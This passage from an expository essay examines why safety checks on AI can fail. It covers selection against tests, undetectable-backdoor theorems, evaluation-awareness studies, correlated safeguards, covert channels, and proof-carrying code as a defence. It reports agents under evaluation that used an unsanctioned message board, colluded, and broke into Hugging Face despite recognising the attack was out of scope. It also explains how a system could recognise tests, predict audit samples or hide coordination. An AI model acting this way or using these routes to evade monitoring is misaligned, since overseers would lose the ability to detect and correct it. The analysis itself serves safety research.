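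In practice, a program like d needs the checker's code and enough computing time to run it. Developers can often deny an AI system both. But the system could get much the same result by recognising when it is being tested, which doesn't require the checker's code.

### Selection without intent

Selection can defeat a check even when no candidate contains any information about the check. Suppose a developer produces 10,000 candidate systems, 1% of them unsafe, and runs a check that misses 5% of the unsafe ones.

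- Unsafe candidates: 10,000 × 0.01 = 100
- Unsafe candidates that pass: 100 × 0.05 = 5
- Safe candidates that pass, if there are no false alarms: 9,900

If the developer picks one of the 9,905 survivors at random, the check cuts the chance of picking an unsafe candidate by a factor of twenty, from 1% to about 0.05%. But developers pick the candidate with the highest score. If unsafe candidates score highest, the developer will pick one of the five unsafe survivors, so the check won't have reduced the risk even though its miss rate is the same.

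Unsafe candidates could well score higher than safe ones in some settings. A coding system that quietly edits the tests will pass more of them than one that tries to repair the program. The advantage needn't be large. If scores follow a bell curve and unsafe candidates score one standard deviation higher on average than safe ones, the winner has about a 1.5% chance of being unsafe, which is worse than picking at random with no check.

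Repeated rounds make the problem worse. Suppose each round makes new candidates by varying the survivors, and the five unsafe ones each leave twice as many descendants as the others because they score better. If the descendants inherit both the fault and whatever made the check miss it, they make up just over half of the population after eleven rounds. Running the same check again won't remove them, but a check with different blind spots might.

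### What cryptography adds

The attacks described so far don't rely on a secret. Cryptographers have also studied what an attacker can do with one, such as planting a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that makes it behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. If standard cryptography is secure, which is a hardness assumption, a dishonest company can add a backdoor to any model. Anyone with the secret key can then alter an application slightly and have it approved. A bank that can only submit applications and look at the answers has no feasible way to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. For some simple kinds of model, inspecting all the weights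 and training data doesn't help either. They conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted source has to accept the risk of a backdoor.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers filters that screen prompts to a language model. Its main theorem assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model and can't see the model's internal workings during use. It also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to set but take a fixed, long computation to solve. Under these assumptions, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model, and some source of harmful prompts for it, such that no filter of this kind can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

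A second theorem concerns filters on a model's output. For every model, there is a second model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's outputs, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The harm depends on consequences in the world that the filter can't compute.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, which goes further than their theorems do. Their prompt theorem shows that some model defeats every fast filter. The theorem doesn't cover filters that read the guarded model's internal activity, like the detector that Cunningham and colleagues built. Ball and colleagues admit that the model they build may be contrived, but they point out that artificial-looking weaknesses have often led to real attacks in cryptography. In 2016, for instance, thieves used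 a weakness that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case to take more than $60 million from the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The example is relevant to outside attackers, because thieves were looking for the weakness, but less so to a model that nobody has sabotaged.

### Defences that skip detection

Even a backdoor that nobody can detect may be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs without detecting them.

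Their example is a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user chooses a random number u and calls the program three times: to compute x + u, then y − u, and then the sum of the two results. The u cancels out. Each call has about a 15% chance of hitting a bad input, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The user never learns which inputs were bad. An attacker who had corrupted the answer for one particular x and y gains nothing, because the calls use random inputs instead.

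Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for machine-learning models whose correct answers are close to certain simple functions, such as linear functions, polynomials and shallow decision trees. The method assumes nothing about the suspect model beyond what a user can verify, but it assumes something about the task. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no such defence can work for every distribution of data. Nobody knows of a comparable structure in the correct answer to a request such as "design an experiment", so there is currently no way to clean such answers.

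Another defence tries to detect the trigger when it arrives. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), an attacker alters a model so that it gives a different answer on one trigger input and on at most a small share ε of all inputs. The defender receives a model and an input, and must say whether the input is the trigger. One strategy is to use the model's answers on other inputs to predict what its answer on this one should be, and flag the input if the actual answer differs.

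With unlimited computing time, this almost always works if ε is far below 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which models of that kind can produce every possible pattern of answers. With limited time, it works for any class of models that can be learned efficiently. Christiano and colleagues also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence covers every circuit of moderate size. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits.

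All of these results require the trigger to be chosen at random. If the attacker chooses it, then in some very simple cases the defender can do no better than guess. This requirement seriously limits the results' relevance to AI safety, because a system that waited for a favourable opportunity would not be waiting for a random input.

### Would training produce such cases?

Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, changes a network's weights a little at a time to reduce its errors on the training examples. Unlike an adversary, it has no secret key and does not search for ways past a safety check. The theorems prove that hard cases exist, but not how often training would come across one, and it might never do so.

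The random programs support this objection, since very few of them were hard. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) also supports it. Kaneko considers an attacker who can plant a backdoor only through the labels on training examples, without touching the weights or the randomness of training. If the model can learn from those examples which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the same rule by running the same training.

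Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers and a set of other lists, the backdoored models recognised new triggers with 86–94% accuracy, and the defenders' models recovered the rule with 85–93% accuracy. A harder rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, as some cryptography does. The backdoored models memorised most of their training examples, but neither they nor the defenders' models did better than chance on new ones.

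Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues by accident, so they probably need a saboteur. But Kaneko's defence assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger. When he used an existing tool to find likely triggers instead, the defence worked for simple rules but mostly failed within its 10,000 examples when the trigger combined ten separate phrases. If a model misbehaved only in a situation that had not yet arisen, there would be no examples to learn from.

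A system can also hide from a test without cryptography if it can tell the test from real use, and current models are getting good at that. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed twelve models 746 transcripts, 413 from safety and capability tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each developer's closed models the newest did best.

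These models were answering a direct question about a transcript. Li and colleagues did not measure whether models make this judgment unprompted or act on it. The transcripts also contain other clues, including differences between the models that wrote the real-use transcripts. These differences accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings, but every model still scored well above chance after a correction for them.

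Other studies bear more directly on behaviour. Li and colleagues report that the research group Apollo saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being tested in up to a third of its runs in experiments on scheming. According to Anthropic, the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in six models, internal activity distinguishes test prompts from real ones. The best evidence that this recognition affects behaviour comes from several experiments cited by Li and colleagues, in which researchers strengthened or suppressed internal signals of this kind and changed the models' safety-related behaviour.

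Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, describes two more findings. Monitors became less reliable when the agents they watched knew about the monitoring, and models trained on descriptions of safety tests refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. A more innocent explanation for the second result is that training on such descriptions makes a model more cautious everywhere. Ruling that out would require showing that the extra refusals disappear outside the tests.

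In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the evaluator METR, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. This makes it hard to keep treating a system under test as passive, though it doesn't show that the agents would have behaved better or worse in real use.

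If a system can tell tests from real use and behaves differently in each, clean test results put no limit on how often it behaves unsafely in real use. Suppose an evaluator runs 3,000 realistic tests and sees no unsafe behaviour. The usual calculation gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure with more than 95% probability. But that calculation assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model remarked so often that it was being tested.

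A system's imperfect ability to tell tests from real use offers only partial protection. A system that misbehaved only when nearly certain it was in real use would pass most tests, though it would miss many chances to misbehave.

None of this evidence shows that a model has concealed dangerous aims from its developers through a series of tests, and the objection about frequency still stands against that claim. The objection is weaker against selection, which can make a check less reliable without any intent to defeat it. If passing the check earns reward during training, then training favours whatever passes, including misbehaviour that the check can't detect. This has happened with monitors that read a model's written reasoning. According to the research that Großmann summarises, training a model against such a monitor can teach it to conceal what it is doing. The random programs are not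 evidence about this effect, because nobody selected them for anything. Pérez-Acle also warns that his figures do not estimate how common adversarial programs are among real agents.

Developers can guard against selection by keeping some checks out of both training and the choice between candidate models, so that nothing has adapted to them. The failure rate on such a check is a fair estimate for the released system, as long as the system doesn't recognise the check. But a developer who finds a fault this way and retrains until it disappears has used the check for selection and needs a new one.

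## Workarounds that rest on an assumption the system can break

Many workarounds assume something about the world, such as that messages arrive on time, that faults are independent or that some calculation takes too long for anyone to finish. The guarantee is only as reliable as the assumption. A proof might limit the chance of failure to one in a billion when the assumption holds, but if the assumption has a 1% chance of being false, the overall chance of failure can be about 1%.

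Engineers can often estimate from experience how likely an assumption is to fail, because disks and cables break at rates that don't depend on the proof. But an AI system might make the assumption false, or notice when it is false and act then. This matters less for designs that only stop making progress when their assumption fails than for designs that lose their protection.

### Agreement when messages may be late

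Suppose several computers hold copies of a bank's records and must agree on whether to accept a payment. Each starts with a vote to accept or reject it, and they exchange messages. No two may decide differently, a unanimous vote must win, and every computer that keeps running must eventually decide. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no deterministic protocol can guarantee all this if messages may take arbitrarily long and one computer may crash.

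The other computers can't tell a crashed computer from a slow one. A situation is open if either decision is still possible, and at least one starting position must be open. To see why, suppose none were, and the possible starting votes were listed from all 0 to all 1, changing one computer's vote at a time. Somewhere on the list, a position that always leads to 0 would sit next to one that always leads to 1, and the two would differ in a single computer's vote. If that computer crashed before sending anything, the others couldn't tell which position they had started from, so they would decide the same way in both, which is a contradiction. The rest of the proof shows that whoever controls the order of delivery can keep the situation open forever while still delivering every message. This can happen without any crash, as long as one is possible.

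The theorem treats the network's timing as an adversary that knows the contents of every computer's memory and chooses the order in which messages arrive. Delays in real networks are rarely that unfavorable. In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), Cynthia Dwork, Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer assumed that delays have an upper limit, but the computers may not know the limit, or it may apply only after some unknown time. In a typical protocol based on this assumption, a coordinator proposes a value, which needs a majority's support to be adopted. If the coordinator seems too slow, another computer takes over. Any two majorities share at least one computer, which keeps a record of what it supported, and the protocol uses that record to stop a later majority from choosing a different value.

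That last step doesn't depend on timing, so if the assumption about delays is false, the computers may never decide, but they won't reach conflicting decisions. *The Honey Badger of BFT Protocols* (Andrew Miller and colleagues, 2016) describes how an attacker can stall a well-known protocol in which computers take turns as coordinator. When one computer has crashed, the attacker delays messages whenever a working computer is coordinator, until the others replace it, and delivers messages promptly when the crashed computer's turn comes. The service stops, but its records stay consistent.

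Michael Ben-Or's *Another Advantage of Free Choice* (1983) describes a method that needs no assumption about delays. When the votes are too evenly split, each computer tosses a coin to choose its next vote, and the computers can decide once the tosses happen to agree. If ten computers toss, the chance that they all match is 2 × (1/2)^10, or one in 512. Large groups can therefore wait a long time, but the chance of waiting for ever is zero.

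Ben-Or's adversary may control every delay and read every computer's memory, but it can't predict the coin tosses. If it could, the tosses would be equivalent to a fixed list of numbers, so the protocol would be deterministic and the 1985 theorem would apply. Even then, no two computers would reach different decisions.

Random checks on an AI's work also depend on the adversary being unable to predict them. Suppose reviewers inspect a random 10% of a system's outputs and recognise misbehaviour when they see it. A system that misbehaves in 50 outputs has a chance of 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, of escaping notice, however clever it is. But if it can predict which outputs the reviewers will inspect, as a program could have predicted the seeded coin flips in Pérez-Acle's experiments, it can escape notice every time. If the assumption is false here, safety can fail as well as progress. Developers can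 do a lot to keep it true by drawing the sample after the system has handed over its work, using a source of randomness that the system can't influence.

### Four copies of one model

A crashed computer sends no false messages, but other faulty machines might. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease considered faulty machines that may send anything, including different messages to different recipients. Without signed messages, tolerating f such machines requires at least 3f + 1 machines in total.

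Three machines can't reliably agree if even one of them is a traitor. Suppose A sends an order to B and C, which then tell each other what they received. B received "attack", but C reports "retreat". Either A sent inconsistent orders or C is lying, and B can't tell which. B has to attack, in case A is honest. By the same reasoning, if C did receive "retreat", C has to retreat. So if A is the traitor and sent both orders, B attacks and C retreats, even though both are honest. With a fourth machine, the three recipients can exchange reports and follow the majority.

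When message delays have a known bound, unforgeable signatures remove this limit, because C can use A's signature to prove what A sent. But that nobody can forge the signatures is itself a hardness assumption.

When timing is uncertain, the figure 3f + 1 also follows from counting. If f of n machines may stay silent, no machine can safely wait for more than n − f replies. Any two groups of n − f machines share at least n − 2f members. To guarantee that at least one shared member is honest, n − 2f must be greater than f, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

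This theory already allows for an intelligent adversary that knows the protocol, coordinates the faulty machines and makes them send any false messages it chooses. The theory limits only the number of faulty machines, to at most f, so the guarantee depends on choosing f correctly.

Designers usually choose f, the number of faults a system can tolerate, by assuming that machines fail independently. If each of four machines fails 1% of the time, two or more fail together only about 0.06% of the time, so a system that tolerates one fault is much more reliable than a single machine. But four copies of one AI model have the same weights, so a prompt that lets an attacker mislead one will probably mislead the rest, as will other misleading inputs. In the extreme case, all four fail together 1% of the time, and the system is no more reliable than a single copy.

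Separate development helps less than one might expect. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities independently write a program to the same specification, then ran all 27 programs on a million test inputs. At least two programs failed on 1,255 of those inputs, far more than if the programs had failed independently, because some inputs were hard for several programmers.

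Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider whether alignment techniques have the same problem. Many developers hope to combine several imperfect techniques so that each catches what the others miss. Suppose a developer replaces one technique that fails with probability 0.01 with ten that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently, the chance that they all fail is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 0.1, ten times that of the single technique.

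Dung and Mai compare seven techniques, including training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, debates between AIs, and Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. They look for general failure modes, meaning conditions that could defeat techniques with little in common. Examples include a sudden jump in AI capabilities and developers' unwillingness to accept the loss of performance that safety may require. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure modes, though they also differ notably.

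This argument is about how the techniques might fail, and nobody has measured how often they fail together. It has some experimental support. As Dung and Mai report, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that training on human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour and training against hostile prompts could all fail to remove a backdoor from a model, even when combined.

Even a small weakness can largely determine the overall failure rate if every safeguard shares it. Suppose ten safeguards are independent except that one condition, which arises 1% of the time, defeats them all. The overall failure rate is then about 1%, and an eleventh safeguard with the same weakness won't lower it. For this reason, Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often favour techniques that fail in different conditions from the rest, even if those techniques fail more often. They also suggest keeping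 some methods in reserve, for example in case AI systems begin to resist shutdown.

Independent safeguards also protect less against a system that can choose when to misbehave. Four safeguards that each fail on a random 10% of actions all fail together on one action in 10,000. A service that performs a million actions a day therefore leaves about 100 of them unprotected. A system that misbehaved rarely and at random would almost never do so on an unprotected action, but a system that could tell when all four safeguards were failing would have about 100 opportunities a day. To do this, it would need detailed information about the safeguards, and developers can try to withhold that information.

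### Protection by difficulty

Other designs let the adversary see almost everything and rely on the rest taking too long to work out. The best-known example is encryption with short keys, which can never be perfectly secret. Claude Shannon explained why in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). If there are more possible messages than keys, an eavesdropper with unlimited time can decrypt an intercepted text with every key and get at most one message per key. Some possible messages will not appear, so the eavesdropper learns that they weren't sent.

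Cryptographers get around this by assuming that the eavesdropper has limited time. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would take about ten trillion years to try them all. But nobody has proved that there is no quicker method, and a general proof would also settle P versus NP.

Voting theorists tried the same workaround. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a deterministic voting rule allows any of three or more candidates to win, then either one voter is a dictator or a voter can sometimes get a better result by misstating their preferences. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, suggested that such manipulation might not matter if working out a successful lie takes too long. They found a rule under which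 the winner is easy to compute but finding such a lie is NP-hard, even for a voter who knows everyone else's ballot.

However, NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and a dishonest voter only has to manipulate one particular election. *Elections Can Be Manipulated Often* (Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan, 2008) studies elections with three candidates and random votes. It proves that under any rule that treats the candidates alike and isn't close to a dictatorship, a random voter who submits a random false ranking has a more than negligible chance of gaining from it. With three candidates, a voter has only six rankings to try, but Marcus Isaksson, Guy Kindler and Elchanan Mossel later extended the result to four or more candidates, where computational difficulty might have prevented manipulation.

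Experiments also counted against the idea. Toby Walsh (2010) tested single transferable vote, a rule that is also NP-hard to manipulate. In almost every election he tried, a computer quickly found a successful lie or proved that there was none.

Encryption has held up better partly because its designers choose the problem and draw the key at random, so they can look for problems that are hard almost every time. Nobody designs the votes in an election to be hard to manipulate. An AI safeguard that relied on a problem being hard to solve would often be more like an election, since its developers don't choose most of the situations a deployed system encounters.

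### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A system can prove that a hardness assumption was always false by finding a fast method for the problem assumed to be hard, though it can't make a true assumption false. In October 2026, AI disproved one of the best-known assumptions in computer science this way.

3-SAT is a version of SAT in which each condition involves at most three variables. A method from 1985 solves it in roughly 1.618^n steps for n variables (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*), and researchers later lowered the base from 1.618. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that for some constant c > 0, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, so no method could bring the base arbitrarily close to 1.

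The blog post Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Leaving out a factor that grows much more slowly, it is

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

The exponent eventually falls below cn for every fixed c, so the hypothesis is false. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal version of Claude found the core of a separate refutation on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Both results have computer-checked proofs.

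People had believed ETH largely because many researchers had looked for a faster method and found none. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) lists reasons for believing several such conjectures, and acknowledges that a record of failed attempts is "not mathematical evidence". In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in such assumptions, but that computer scientists probably wouldn't disprove them soon. His examples included a stronger version of ETH, which has now been disproved too.

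His forecast was reasonable, because a record of failed attempts is some evidence of what people with similar abilities will find. It is much weaker evidence of what an adversary better at searching for algorithms will find.

The refutation does not break any encryption in use, because OpenAI's algorithm becomes faster than older methods only on extremely large inputs. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms.

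Even a practical algorithm of this kind wouldn't necessarily help a code-breaker. It applies to SAT formulas with a fixed limit on the size of each condition, and translating another problem into such a formula can add a great many variables. Fortnow points out that it therefore gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. A 128-bit cipher translates into a formula with thousands of variables, so a method that is only somewhat better than exponential in the number of variables may be slower than trying all the keys. The widely used RSA system is based on factoring, for which faster-than-exponential methods have existed for decades, and its users have coped by choosing longer keys. P versus NP remains open.

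The refutation does undermine many theorems of the form "if ETH is true, this problem is hard". The problems may still be hard, but these theorems are no longer evidence that they are.

A false hardness assumption can also help defenders. The theorems about undetectable backdoors and unbeatable prompts rest on such assumptions, so a faster algorithm could in principle make some of those backdoors and prompts detectable.

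AI has meanwhile found weaknesses that do affect encryption in use. On December 2, 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). They did not name the affected systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the accompanying advice that elliptic-curve methods with 256-bit keys, which protect much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He thinks RSA may be fine as a stopgap. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve methods were affected.

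Zvi (2026) writes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that the warning followed unpublished findings by both OpenAI and Anthropic. Nothing public so far connects these findings to the refutation of ETH.

### Agents that were supposed to be separate

Developers often run AI agents in sealed environments, partly to contain any damage. They also rely on separation when they treat several runs as independent evidence or expect one AI to report on another.

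Complete separation is hard to achieve on shared machines. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson pointed out that a program forbidden to write files or send messages can still signal by varying how heavily it uses the processor, which a second program can measure. Security engineers call this a covert channel. They often can't eliminate such channels, so they try to slow them down. The US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers treated channels slower than one bit per second as acceptable in most settings.

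That limit is sensible for protecting a large archive, but at one bit per second, a 256-bit key leaks in a little over four minutes. Agents that already share a plan need only one bit to signal when to act. Agents allowed to exchange text can pass much more hidden information. Großmann cites work by Motwani and colleagues (2024) showing that AI agents can hide coordination inside ordinary-looking messages.

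The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 communicated far less subtly. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Großmann reports that METR called it a "misalignment incident" because agents recognised that OpenAI did not intend the attack and continued anyway. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

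When the isolation failed, the agents lost any independence they had. An evaluator who believed the agents were separate might have treated 1,200 runs as 1,200 independent observations. Once the agents could read one another's messages, one agent's discovery could reach all of them, and agents could take the others' behavior as a reason to join in. The quoted agent evidently did, though we can't tell from a single remark how many others did. Communication can also defeat a Byzantine protocol without breaking any of its rules, if a fault spreads from one machine until more than f are faulty.

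The incident is weaker evidence against isolation in general. These agents were taking a hacking test, so they were unusually likely to look for gaps and find them. A computer with no outside connection would also have stopped them from reaching Hugging Face. But an agent confined that strictly can't browse the web, use online services or work with colleagues' files.

### Publishing an assumption and inviting attacks

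Cryptographers have worked against intelligent opponents for well over a century, and they see value in an assumption even when an enemy might attack it. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Modern cryptographers go further by publishing their exact assumptions and inviting everybody to prove them wrong.

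People do try to break the assumptions that cryptography rests on. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers that had reached the fourth round of a US government selection process. Their program recovered a key in about an hour on a single processor core. The underlying idea had survived about eleven years of study, but few people depended on SIKE yet.

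AI adds a very capable attacker to this process, so it means more when an assumption survives. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic published quantum algorithms for problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Several new encryption standards assume that such problems are hard. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the speed-up appears only for lattices whose structure has an extremely large "degree", while the standards use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024. He advises people already using the standards to do nothing for now. Valsorda finds the result encouraging because it suggests that the AI companies are examining these standards and that this is the best attack they have found.

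The companies have not published all their discoveries, which weakens his inference. But the US National Security Agency (NSA), which has been told about the unpublished ones, is urging people to adopt the same lattice standards, and that is a fairly good sign.

Cryptographers also plan for their assumptions to fail. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the agency's advice stresses the ability to replace an algorithm as much as the algorithm's strength. An organisation that knows where it uses each algorithm can replace one that fails. But the replacement can't protect messages that adversaries have already recorded, and the NSA warns that they are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later.

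AI developers could copy much of this, most easily for isolation. A developer can describe a sealed environment exactly, hire people and use AI systems to try to break out of it, and recognise a successful escape. It's much harder to do the same for the assumption that two safeguards won't fail together. Anyone can check a claimed factorisation by multiplying the factors, but no similar test can show that safeguards will stay independent in untested situations. Replacing a failed assumption is also easier in cryptography, where several rival methods are often ready.

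Some people oppose open research. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already made AI companies shut down their AI cryptography research and has proposed rules for future work. He argues that telling the companies to stop is unwise and won't work. A pause might give organisations time to replace weak encryption before anyone publishes an attack. It would also leave fewer friendly researchers looking for weaknesses, while hostile governments could continue.

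Developers may also have to use the systems they are trying to constrain to look for flaws in those constraints, since AI now finds weaknesses that people missed for decades. If an AI reports a way out of its sealed environment, the developer can test the report whatever the AI's motives, but if it reports finding none, the developer has to trust that it searched thoroughly and answered honestly.

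## Making an untrusted system prove its case

A developer can check a proof without trusting the AI that produced it, but may have to trust an AI's report that a search found nothing. The certificate workaround relies on evidence that can be checked, as a proof can. A strong system that may be dishonest does the hard work of finding the evidence, and a much weaker checker verifies it.

### Programs that carry their own proofs

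An operating system's kernel sometimes receives a program from a stranger and has to decide whether to run it. The eBPF verifier handles this by looking for a proof of safety itself. George Necula and Peter Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), made the stranger supply the proof instead, and called the result proof-carrying code. It works like this:

1. The kernel publishes a policy, such as "read only from the network packet you are given".
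2. A programmer writes a program. Fixed rules turn the program and the policy into a logical formula which, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the policy.
3. The programmer finds a proof of the formula and attaches it to the program.
4. The kernel works out the formula again, from the program it actually received, and checks that the attached proof proves it.
5. If so, the kernel runs the program at full speed with no further checks.

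Take a program that reads one byte of a packet, where `i` is a whole number that can't be negative:

```
if i < length:
    read(packet[i])
```

The formula is "if i < length, then i < length", which has a one-line proof. If somebody deletes the program's first line before it reaches the kernel, the formula becomes "i < length, whatever i is", which is false, so the old proof is no longer valid. If somebody alters the program and the proof is still valid, the altered program also obeys the policy.

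A proof is a list of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so checking ends when the list does. Necula and Lee's kernel checked the proof for each of their packet filters in 1 to 3 milliseconds. Finding a proof is an open-ended search that may never succeed. The kernel avoids the undecidable problem by leaving the search to the programmer. It still rejects safe programs that arrive without a valid proof, so it raises false alarms, as any sound checker does. But the programmer can now put unlimited effort, including an AI's, into reducing them.

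A correct proof checker rejects false proofs even if the programmer is hostile and knows every detail of how the checker works. Testing and sampling are weaker safeguards, because a system can recognise a test or predict a badly chosen sample.

### Seventeen million lines of Lean

For a long time, few people used such methods because proofs were laborious to write. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) predicted that AI would change this. At the time, the best result it could cite was a system that had proved 82.6% of the theorems from one library.

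According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and was too long for any person to read. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that further computer checks confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version from November 25.

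Anyone can accept a proof in Lean without trusting the person, company or AI that found it. They do have to trust Lean's kernel, which checks each step, and somebody has to read the statement of the theorem. The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean, because its library already defines the zeta function. Those lines need careful reading, because the kernel would also accept a correct proof of a slightly different statement.

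Proofs without this protection still depend on human readers. OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, then withdrew three over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check.

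People can now check enormous proofs from an AI they don't trust, at least in mathematics. Mathematics is the most favourable case because its claims concern abstract objects with agreed definitions, so a faulty sensor can't invalidate a proof about the zeta function.

### From theorems to machines

Tegmark and Omohundro want to use proofs to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. No system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, so even a superintelligence trying to deceive its makers couldn't produce a valid proof that a program meets a safety requirement when it doesn't.

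They would design hardware to work only when given such proofs. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use an AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to synthesise its DNA, and spread it with drones. If the design software, the synthesis machine and the drones all required a proof of safety before operating, the attack could fail at any stage.

They expect most of the programs that carry proofs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose workings they consider too messy to verify. A network would learn a task, and another AI would then extract what it had learned as code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small demonstration in which he and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, used an automated tool to turn it into a Python program, and proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. People already knew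 how to program addition, but nobody knows how to write out most of a language model's abilities as a program, so it's unclear how far this method extends.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Tegmark and Omohundro, generalizes the idea. A guaranteed safe system has a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and a specification of the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a proof that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification. The proof may set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

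### What a proof of safety assumes

A valid proof protects people only if the checker is correct, the formal model matches the hardware and the world, and the specification rules out the harm they care about.

The checker is the easiest of these to get right. Tegmark and Omohundro mention one for the Metamath language that is only 300 lines long. Larger checkers have bugs. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau et al., 2020) reports that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, which later verified the busy beaver proofs. An AI rewarded for each accepted proof could learn to exploit such a bug. But different teams can write checkers for the same logic, and a false proof would then have to get past all of them.

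Mistakes are more common in what a proof takes for granted. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three such systems and found 16 bugs. Most were where verified code met unverified software, the rest were in the specifications and verification tools, and none were in the verified protocols.

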